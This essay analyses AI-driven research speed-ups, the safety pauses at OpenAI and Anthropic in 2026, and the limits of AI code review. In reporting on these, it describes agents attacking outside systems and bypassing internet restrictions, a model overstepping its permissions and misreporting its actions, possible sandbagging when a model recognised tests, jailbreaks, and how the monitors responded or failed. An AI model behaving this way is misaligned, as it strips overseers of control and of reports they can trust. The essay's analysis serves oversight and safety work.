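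Davidson came to think it much more likely that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderately more likely that progress would keep accelerating after that, even without more compute. He was much more confident than before that better models add a lot of research labour, but only slightly more confident that extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. He also thought a given amount of research had brought somewhat more progress than he had expected.

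The assessment surprised some people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and noted that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier. That estimate came from the same company as the assessment, so it adds little independent support.

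Later in November, Naam challenged the benchmarks behind many of these forecasts. A benchmark needs tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, which favours tidy problems over the messier ones people meet at work. Forecasts based on such tasks imply that by 2027, AI systems should complete on their own work that would take a person years. Naam argued that the gap between these forecasts and the workplace data from OpenAI and Google was widening every month.

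His evidence is more relevant to the forecasts than to METR's finding, because it comes from other companies and METR claimed a doubling only for well-defined tasks. Both could be right if agents are improving quickly at tasks with clear answers and more slowly at others. Those other tasks would then take up a growing share of the remaining work, as in Amdahl's law, and many of them would still need people.

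METR's researchers also see a measurement problem. On 20 November, they published new evidence on publicly available models in a paper whose title describes capabilities as improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In the week of METR's assessment, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, though Cotra thought it had already done so.

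The public numbers leave room for disagreement, since METR's estimate of 1.9 is just below two and its confidence interval extends well to either side. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood relative to the policy.

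## How safety testing and release approval affect the schedule

The faster pace METR measured at Anthropic is an average over a year in which Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their own work for safety reasons. How much such a stop delays the next model depends on whether it holds up a release to customers, the use of a model inside the company, or a training run.

### From a trained model to a release

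Before releasing a model, a developer measures its dangerous capabilities, lets outsiders test it, builds safeguards and tries to break them, writes up the results and decides whether to go ahead. These steps overlap, and some begin while the model is still in training.

Capability tests determine which safeguards a company's safety framework requires. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company tested its Astra model against this definition. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra's training data might have included some of the test material, so it built another test from 20 serious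 flaws disclosed more recently. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system. Such testing takes more work as models improve, because a perfect score doesn't show how much further a model's abilities go.

Outside testers check a company's conclusions, but they don't always make the release decision easier. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggested that its biological capabilities had barely improved since GPT-6 Astra, but Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, as Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. When results conflict, someone has to work out why or choose the more cautious reading.

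Work on safeguards alternates between testing and repair. In red-teaming, people or AI systems attack a model to find its weaknesses, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its refusals. After engineers fix a weakness, they repeat the earlier attacks to make sure none of them works. OpenAI did this for Astra with its newest automated attackers. On the company's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

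The developer then describes the tests and safeguards in a public report called a system card. Release depends on a judgement about whether the safeguards are good enough. For Astra, OpenAI concluded that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which no single test score can establish.

A company can also approve part of a release. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to some cybersecurity customers on 3 September while other paying customers had to wait, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. It limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI had also released GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a limited preview for trusted partners at the request of the US government.

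### Time spent testing and time spent on repairs

Developers seldom publish how long each step took. One of the clearer records is for o1-preview, the early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. According to OpenAI's system card for o1, outside testers had access to o1-preview for about six weeks, from early August to mid-September 2024, and to o1 itself starting in October. They tested versions from different stages of training, so some of their work ran alongside development and did not add to the schedule.

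In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut some testers' time from months to days. The worry was that competition left too little time to find dangerous abilities before release. Testing could still delay releases that year. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*, OpenAI twice postponed a model with downloadable weights (the numbers set in training) within four weeks, because it could not take the weights back once people had them.

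By 2026, OpenAI was also asking for evidence before internal use and during training. A few days of testing just before release can therefore follow months of earlier tests. The length of that final period is now a poorer guide to how thoroughly a company has tested a model than it was in 2025. Outside testers do not necessarily get more time than before.

Finding a fault can take much longer than fixing it. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two security flaws, at first thought them useless to attackers, and then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The product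 was already public, so neither the search nor the repair delayed its release.

OpenAI took much longer to strengthen Astra's safeguards than to decide that they needed strengthening. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in the model, a conclusion it had reached the day before. The first customers got Astra 27 days after the announcement. During that time, OpenAI ran further tests while strengthening the safeguards, and it has not said how long each took. The finding delayed the release by at most 27 days, since Astra might not have been ready on 7 August anyway.

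Outside reviewers can also publish their findings before they have verified the developer's fixes. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers gave the company a 61-page report and published a summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the visit ended. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI was already expanding the monitoring during the visit, and there is no sign that it delayed Astra to wait for the report.

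### Release gates and internal gates

Testing and approval before public release delay customers' access but need not slow research if the company's staff already use the model. Testing and approval before internal use keep researchers working with an older model for longer. If the company holds up a training run, it also delays the resulting model.

Suppose a new model makes a company's research 20 percent faster than the old model did, and the company is using the new model to develop its successor.

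| What the company holds up for 30 days | Delay to the successor |
|---|---|
| Public release, with the new model already in internal use | None |
| Internal use of the new model | 5 days |
| The successor's training run | Up to 30 days |

Suppose safety testing keeps researchers from using a new model for 30 days, and the model would speed up their work by 20%. With the model, they would do 36 days' worth of work at the old rate in that time. Without it they do 30, and they make up the missing 6 in 5 days once they have the model, so the testing delays research by 5 days. If the model doubled the speed of research, the delay would be 15 days, so approval requirements for internal use matter more as models become more useful to researchers. Holding up a training run for 30 days delays research by less than 30 days if the researchers use the time for work they would otherwise have done later.

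Release approval can still affect research indirectly. The engineers who fix a model's safeguards might otherwise have worked on the next model, and a company that loses months of revenue can buy fewer processors.

OpenAI set conditions on Astra's internal use as well as its release. Before staff could use it as a coding agent, the model had to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend and accepts their limits. A period of restricted access followed. In another case, OpenAI restored limited internal access to a model built for long tasks only after adding new controls, IT Brief New Zealand reported. The controls were deliberately strict and slowed the people who used the model, and OpenAI then adjusted them to interrupt legitimate work less often.

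### OpenAI's pauses from July to October 2026

OpenAI stopped or held back work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026, for different reasons.

| Date | What OpenAI held up | What it wanted before continuing |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 July, for two weeks | Reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models intended for release | More secure research environments and wider monitoring |
| From 7 August | Astra work that fell short of new security rules | A move to environments that met the rules |
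| Until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | Security rules in force and more evidence of aligned behaviour |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A repair and more red-teaming |
| From 28 September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A better-behaved model |

The July pause followed the discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company first stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way of running code, then reviewed each kind of work separately to decide whether it could safely resume. This process resembled a review queue, but some of the work needed technical changes as well as permission.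 More reviewers could have examined the cases faster, but insecure systems would still have had to wait for those changes.

Security engineering was also the main shortage in August. OpenAI required the strictest protections for any work involving Astra, and on 18 August "a significant number" of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to environments that provided them. The company moved safety and alignment research first. It acknowledged that the new standards had required substantial engineering and caused "delays to frontier research". Money seems to have been less of a problem. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

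OpenAI kept most of the processors in use by moving them to other models. Its published percentages imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the processors in question, and that total use fell by only about 2 percent. The restriction could still have delayed Astra's successors considerably, because the reassigned processors were now doing other work.

OpenAI also delayed its largest RL run until it was confident enough to continue. It first used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. This can be slow, because the result of one small run may determine what to test in the next. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It has not published the large run's original start date, so the length of the delay is uncertain.

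The internal restrictions continued after Astra's release in early September, so customers could use Astra while some of the developer's researchers were still waiting to run experiments.

### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline sent questions to a public chatbot. In its safety case, the structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. The company stopped the run and later paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as Business Standard reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI decided never to resume training that model, so the computing already used on it was largely wasted.

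The pause ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's count of 11 days, which starts on the day of the incident. Work on some models stopped later, so their pause was shorter.

Before restarting training, OpenAI required further red-teaming and proof that the original gap was closed. Its AI agents then found previously unknown faults in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. After July, the company had kept a few internet connections for metrics, logging and authentication. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of them, Business Standard reported in *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Testing therefore added to the repairs OpenAI had to make. The company has not said how it divided the time between finding the faults and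 fixing them.

When training resumed, OpenAI cut off internet access entirely for frontier training, and it intends to keep it off until it considers its safeguards adequate. Until then, for any task that needs the live web, researchers have to give the model a stored copy or leave the task out.

The pause also covered the use of frontier models inside the company, so OpenAI's researchers may have gone several days without their best agents as well as their training runs. If those agents made research 20 percent faster than the next-best ones, losing them for 11 days would set researchers back about two days, much less than the possible delay to training.

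The July and September pauses together stopped RL on OpenAI's most advanced models for about 25 of the 73 days from 20 July to 1 October. This delay is much larger and better documented than any that frontier developers have reported from code review. A human decision held up the work, but most of the time went into securing systems and gathering evidence, so the pauses do not show a shortage of reviewers.

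In the incident itself, slow human action let the work go on for too long instead of delaying it. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were then unsure whether it should have been stopped. Someone stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a highest-priority alert as false within 30 minutes.

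A slow reviewer delays work only if the work has to wait for approval. If work can continue until someone objects, a slow review doesn't delay development, but it weakens control. To find out whether approval limits its speed, a company therefore has to check whether work continues while a review is pending.

### How OpenAI shelved one Astra and released the next

On 28 September, during the training pause, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. A different model was involved in the incident eight days earlier. Internal tests had found that Astra sometimes did more than it had permission to do and misreported its actions. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on those points.

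In this case the test results were already in, and quicker approval would only have meant accepting a model that OpenAI considered unsatisfactory. Part of the problem may have been a trade-off in training. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reported that the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks. An agent that keeps trying is more useful, but it may also be more likely to bypass restrictions it should respect. OpenAI needed a model that would persist without overstepping, and adding reviewers at the end could not produce one.

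The decision held up only one product. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*). Customers could also keep using GPT-6 Astra. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high standard for models it releases to users. A model can therefore fail the release test and still be acceptable for some internal research, but it is not publicly known whether OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra.

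GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, about seven weeks after OpenAI shelved its predecessor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) linked the gap to work on stronger safeguards. The seven weeks between the two announcements also include ordinary development of the new model, so they don't measure how long approval took.

The system card gives OpenAI's case for the release. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in biological and chemical capabilities. It was also OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach High in AI self-improvement, the framework's category for helping to build better AI. During testing, OpenAI found that the model had become easier to jailbreak in some respects, and it adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. It applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet and planned to offer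 the version with fewer hacking restrictions only to a small, separately approved group.

OpenAI approved GPT-6.2 Astra even though it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. Poor reporting had been one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. That model and GPT-6.2 Astra may have differed greatly in how often or how seriously they misreported, and OpenAI had other safeguards to consider, but the published results don't show how much misreporting it would accept. Another company, or OpenAI under more commercial pressure, could set a different limit with the same tests.

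More time for the same tests might not have made reviewers more confident. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and Mowshowitz suspected that the newer model had deliberately underperformed on some biological tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, repeating that test makes the score more precise without making it a better guide to ordinary behaviour. Reviewers would then need better tests.

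OpenAI used the new models internally before releasing them to the public. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that many employees used the smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, as their default. Research could therefore get some of the benefit before the release decision.

### Anthropic's narrower pauses

Anthropic at first took a different public position from OpenAI. On 14 August, it said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But in a post on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks, with the software and tools a model uses to attempt them.

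The two statements are compatible, because a company can stop training in some environments while continuing to train its most capable models in others. This also makes the delay hard to compare with OpenAI's. A pause of several weeks might have little effect on the schedule if the riskier environments were a small part of the training plan, or if Anthropic could run the safer ones first and return to the others later. The effect would be much larger if the next model depended on skills learned in the riskier environments.

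Halting outside evaluations delays evidence about the model, which slows development only if the company waits for that evidence before continuing. If it doesn't wait, the schedule stays the same, but the company knows less about the model when it decides how to proceed.

The testers lacked a safe place to work. OpenAI reported in August that a configuration error had let models get online during a set of exercises run by Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI. The exercises were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic's models had also attacked outside organisations during misconfigured tests. A test of hacking ability has to be realistic enough to reveal what the model can do without letting it reach anyone else's computers. As models become better at escaping, building that environment takes a larger share of the testing time.

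### The continuing cost of monitoring

Monitoring lets a company resume work before it is certain that nothing will go wrong, but it uses computing power as long as the work continues. OpenAI estimated in August that its new system adds roughly 20 percent to the inference it monitors, though this varies widely by kind of work. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference because the model makes many attempts at tasks.

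In OpenAI's monitoring system, small detectors examine the model's internal activity for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. Only a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers the highest-priority alert to staff. OpenAI requires this monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and whenever Astra uses tools.

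The 20 percent applies only to the monitored inference. If that inference makes up 60 percent of a training run's computing, monitoring adds 12 percent to the run's total computing. Without extra processors, a run that would have taken 100 days takes 112. At that rate, monitoring would delay about four months of training by two weeks, the length of OpenAI's pause. A company with spare processors could avoid the delay by adding them to the run.

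The amount of staff time required depends mostly on false alarms. Suppose each training run sets off one false alarm a week and stops for three hours while staff investigate. A single run loses less than 2 percent of its time. With 50 runs, however, staff receive about seven alerts a day, and under OpenAI's rule they have 30 minutes to clear each one or pause the run. More processors would not reduce this work, so the company would need more people on call, or detectors that raised fewer false alarms without missing more real problems.

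## Replacing human reviewers with AI reviewers

A developer can have AI systems write code and do most of the checking, leaving people to review a small part. If each engineer produces eight times as much code as in 2024, as at Anthropic, and people read only an eighth of it, they have no more to read than they did then, so the review queue need not grow even if the company hires no one. The risk depends on what the AI reviewers miss and whether staff can still tell when something has gone wrong.

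### One change under four arrangements

In an invented example, an engineer asks a coding agent to speed up a program that removes duplicate documents from a model's training data. The agent makes the program compare only the first 500 characters of each document. The tests pass because no two different test documents start the same way. But many source code files begin with the same licence notice, so the program now treats them as duplicates and deletes most of them, leaving far less code for training the next model.

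Under automated review, a second agent reads every change, runs the tests and perhaps writes some of its own. If it tries two different files with the same opening, it finds the fault and blocks the merge within minutes. Otherwise the change is merged, possibly without any person having read it.

Risk-based review also sends some changes to people. The classifier that the Claude Code team uses to set the number of human approvals works this way. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposed a stricter version for banks and other regulated industries. The level of review depends on whether regulators require human oversight of the function, how directly the code affects customers, whether the company can reverse the change, and whether the change involves personal data. For a new loan-approval threshold, a person approves the plan before the agent writes code and authorises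 the result before release. A change to the transfer screen of a banking app needs one human approval, at the end. An extra field in an internal log goes live automatically.

The duplicate remover would probably go live automatically too, unless the company had listed training data as a function that needs human oversight, because it is an internal tool and an engineer can restore the old version quickly. Treating it as low-risk would be a mistake at an AI company, where the fault could spoil a training run that takes weeks. A frontier developer would have to sort changes by their possible effect on its models. Kang estimated that graduated review would preserve 84 to 97 percent of the agents' speed, but this figure was calculated rather than measured at a company.

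A third option is sampling, in which people read a random share of the changes. If they read 5 percent, they have a 5 percent chance of picking the duplicate remover. Sampling is better at revealing a recurring problem. Suppose a company merges 2,000 changes a month and 20 of them contain a serious fault. A random 5 percent sample, or 100 changes, has about a 64 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the reader recognises the fault, the company learns that its agents make such mistakes, but most of the other faulty changes are already in use.

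Under management by exception, people look at a change only when something triggers an alarm. If the company had set an alarm for a sudden rise in deleted documents, someone might investigate the same day. Without that alarm, the first sign of trouble could be a new model that is worse at programming. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described the steps by which companies adopt AI, and placed Anthropic on step 3, "pushing toward 4". According to Bodkin and colleagues, people at step 3 already manage development only by exception, relying on automatic reviews and controls over what the agents receive. At step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and Claude starts most of them.

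### What automated reviewers catch

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 percent after it introduced its own AI reviewer. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, Anthropic's team plotted how many bugs the reviewer found against the number of agents and the thoroughness of the review. The team chose the heaviest version because it concluded that this added a lot of robustness at relatively little extra cost.

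Comments are only a rough measure of faults caught, and the June essay gives a more direct one. Anthropic examined past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs responsible before they reached production. Those bugs had got past any checks the company used at the time, so catching a third of them would be a real improvement.

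This is evidence for adding an AI reviewer, but not for removing the human one. Faults that human reviewers caught never became incidents, so the analysis doesn't show whether the AI reviewer would have caught them too. Suppose human reviewers catch 80 out of 100 faults and the AI reviewer would catch a third of the other 20. Using both leaves about 13 faults. Using the AI reviewer alone could leave from 13 to 93, depending on how many of the 80 it catches. Anthropic could narrow that range by running the AI reviewer on old changes in which human reviewers had found faults.

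The one-third figure means little without the number of false alarms, since a reviewer that objected to every change would have caught every bug. Some of the remaining two-thirds of the bugs may have come from heavy traffic or interactions between services, which are hard to see in a single change. Others may have been visible in the code, and a better reviewer would help only with those. Anthropic also said its engineers wrote the code behind these incidents. Claude may make different mistakes, and a Claude reviewer may be worse at noticing them.

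*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured both missed faults and false alarms. The researchers had three Claude models review 90 patches (small code changes) that AI agents had written to fix reported problems in Django, a toolkit for building websites. All 90 patches had passed the original tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. The models could read the whole codebase and run their own tests. Each model worked at three effort settings, which control how much it reasons and checks before it answers.

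| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 2 of 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 3 of 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 4 of 35 |

Opus, the strongest of the three, raised few false alarms but accepted almost half of the wrong patches even at high effort. It caught one more wrong patch at high effort than at medium, while its average cost rose from about 9 to 12 cents a review. If one in six incoming patches (about 17 percent) were wrong, about 9 percent of the patches Opus accepted at high effort would be wrong. That reduction is useful for 12 cents a review, but a company that relied on Opus alone would still merge many wrong patches.

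The test was hard by design, since every wrong patch had already passed the project's own tests. It may also have been unfair to the reviewers. In 32 of the 55 cases, Claude Opus 5.5, one of the three models tested, later judged that the problem report did not require the behaviour that the stricter test checked for. Some of the apparent misses may therefore have been reasonable decisions, though the researchers thought a person should repeat this check. Shen and Zhang work for a firm whose software has an AI reviewer check every change, so they had no obvious reason to make such reviewers look weak.

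### When the writer and the reviewer share a blind spot

A second check helps most when it catches the faults that the first one misses. Suppose the writer and the reviewer each miss 10 percent of possible faults. If their misses are independent, 1 percent of faults get past both, but if they miss the same faults, 10 percent get through and the review catches nothing. Engineers call this overlap correlated error. In the invented example, a model that mistakes documents with the same opening for duplicates when writing the code may make the same mistake when reviewing it.

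Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they are copies of the same model. The middle column of the table assumes that each copy still misses 10 percent of faults, but that every copy misses the same 4 percent and the copies miss other faults independently.

| Reviewers after the writer | Faults that pass if misses are independent | If 4% are invisible to every copy | If all miss the same faults |
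|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.4% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 4.02% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 4.00% | 10% |

A written specification can help. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that without one, an AI reviewer can only compare the code with itself, not with what people intended. If the engineer had written that the program may delete a document only when its full text matches that of another, even a copy of the model that wrote the code would have had a rule to check the code against.

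Much of the research on shared blind spots uses questions with fixed answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of benchmarks, they gave the same answer about 60 percent of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put that rate at 87 percent. In that study, a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on about 90 percent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98 percent of the time, but the vote did not show which one.

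Two models sometimes give the same wrong answer by chance, because a multiple-choice question has few wrong options. With three wrong options, two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) adjusted for this and still found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them. The paper also found that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

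Programs show the same pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers worked separately from one specification, but used coding agents instead. The agents produced 48 programs, which were each run on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 if failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The human programmers in 1986 had also made overlapping mistakes, so a human reviewer is not a fully independent check either.

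Having three programs vote on each answer still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the success rate from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the possible gain.

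Both experiments compared writers with other writers, whereas Song tested reviewers. The test used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Opus found 43 percent of the errors between them, while one review by Opus and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 57 percent. The mixed pair may have done better simply because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could easily be chance. Single rounds of Opus reviews also found anywhere from 29 to 56 of the 150 errors, which makes any one comparison unreliable.

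A developer needs to know how often its AI reviewer misses the faults that its own coding agents make. Public data can't show this. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that public records rarely identify the model behind an agent or a reviewer, and that nobody has a complete list of the real defects. A frontier developer knows which models wrote and reviewed each of its changes, and could compare those records with the faults found later.

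### Approval without understanding

Even if AI reviewers caught most faults, people could gradually lose the knowledge they need to supervise those reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that greater automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because people's skills fade. A person who steps in only when the automation fails has to handle the hardest cases with little practice.

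Management by exception puts engineers in the position of approving changes they can't evaluate. Suppose the alarm for deleted documents goes off. The engineer on duty has never read the program, so she asks an agent to find the cause. The agent proposes a fix, another agent approves it, and she authorises the change because both agree. The records show that a named person approved the change, but not that she had no basis for disagreeing.

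Randomised experiments suggest that relying on AI can interfere with learning the skills that reviewers need. Shen and Tamkin (2026; not the Shen who tested AI reviewers) studied developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Bodkin and colleagues report that using AI in these experiments impaired the developers' conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, and on average did not make them significantly more efficient. Reviewers need all three skills to judge someone else's code. The experiments studied people learning something new, so they don't show that experienced engineers lose skills they already have. The greater risk may be to future reviewers, who could join a company after its agents have taken over the work that taught their predecessors.

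Some researchers at frontier developers say they are losing their understanding of their own work. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI said he barely looked at raw code any more and wrote that researchers were losing "the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models. His pseudonymous colleague said there was "no choice but to ask another astra" to read what the first one had produced. An Anthropic employee quoted in the June essay described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". These are individual remarks, but they come from companies where people still formally direct and approve the work. Comprehension audits could show how common the experience is, which can't be determined from approval rates or even the falling number of review comments in open-source projects.

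### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., March 2026) introduced the term "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight AI development needs and how much it gets. Oversight here means understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for example by checking AI-written work for errors. A company's oversight capacity consists of its expertise, staff time and tools. A company that has this capacity may still decide not to use it, in order to save time or money.

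Hours of review show roughly how the gap can change. In this example, a team's agents triple the work that someone needs to check.

| Situation | Hours needed | Hours from people | Equivalent hours from AI reviewers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 100 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| People keep reviewing as before | 300 | 90 | 200 | 10 |
| People trust the AI and review less | 300 | 30 | 200 | 70 |
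| AI reviewers share the writers' blind spots | 300 | 90 | 100 | 110 |

The company does the same amount of AI reviewing in all three later cases. The gap grows when people respond by checking less, or when the AI checks are worth less than they appear. Real oversight can't be added up this simply, because many hours of skimming can't replace one hour spent finding out why a program works.

Chan and colleagues described several ways automation could narrow the gap. It can take over routine work, leaving researchers more time to check results. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with employees. Better AI tools may find faults more cheaply than people can, and more capable agents may make fewer mistakes.

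Other effects of automation would widen the gap between the oversight a company needs and what its staff can provide. Agents produce more code and experiments, and some of their results may be too unfamiliar for people to follow. The company may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose their detailed knowledge of the codebase. If each new model is a larger advance than the last, a single bad decision also does more harm, so the company needs more oversight even if the number of decisions stays the same.

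The paper compares AI-assisted oversight with high-level programming languages. Programmers used to write instructions close to those the processor carries out. Now they write in languages that are easier to understand, and a program called a compiler translates the code. Hardly anyone reads the translation, yet software has become more complex and still behaves roughly as intended. On this view, people could stop reading ordinary code and review specifications and results instead.

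The comparison is only partly convincing. A compiler follows fixed rules and preserves what the programmer wrote, while an agent has to decide many things that the request leaves open. A program that compares only the first 500 characters, for example, has a limit that nobody asked for. Specifications would have to become much more complete, or tests much better, before engineers could ignore agents' code as safely as they ignore a compiler's output.

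A developer can test part of its oversight by attacking it. Chan and colleagues proposed "oversight red-teaming", in which an AI system tries to subvert research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, while the developer checks whether its normal safeguards detect the attempt. If the attacker were the same model that writes the developer's code, the exercise would also show whether the AI reviewers miss that model's sabotage. Catching the sabotage wouldn't prove that the reviewers also catch the model's unintentional mistakes, which can be just as harmful and harder to recognise.

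### The case for AI review and the case for slowing down

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argued that AI agents should take over routine review because human review was never as good as companies assumed. He cited research at Microsoft suggesting that reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and rarely find deep logic errors. An agent can examine the whole file, the tests, the documentation and the history of every function, and it doesn't get tired. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working time on review, and a change often waits more than a day for useful comments.

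Monperrus argues that requiring people to approve AI-written code makes matters worse, because reviewers fall behind and start approving anything that looks right and passes its tests. In a separate essay, he stated the argument as a rule: "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker." The software company that doubled its output provides some support for this, since its reviewers approved many more changes without comment. An AI reviewer that misses many faults could still be an improvement if the alternative is a tired person skimming the code.

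Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which a named person must be legally responsible. He also acknowledged that a model may overlook the kinds of security flaw it tends to create, and that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewer inside a change. For missed faults, he recommended requiring several independent agents to agree, but even different models fail together more often than chance would predict, which weakens this remedy. Part of his evidence was agents' high scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, but Shen and colleagues cite a study in which stricter tests rejected about a fifth of the leading agents' passing solutions on the benchmark's vetted version.

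In *The Final Bottleneck*, the software developer Armin Ronacher argued that when one part of a process becomes much faster, the team has to limit what enters the next part. The open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 pull requests open at once. In a backlog that large, many changes wait so long that they become too outdated to merge. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust. This wastes some good work, but the maintainers can handle the rest.

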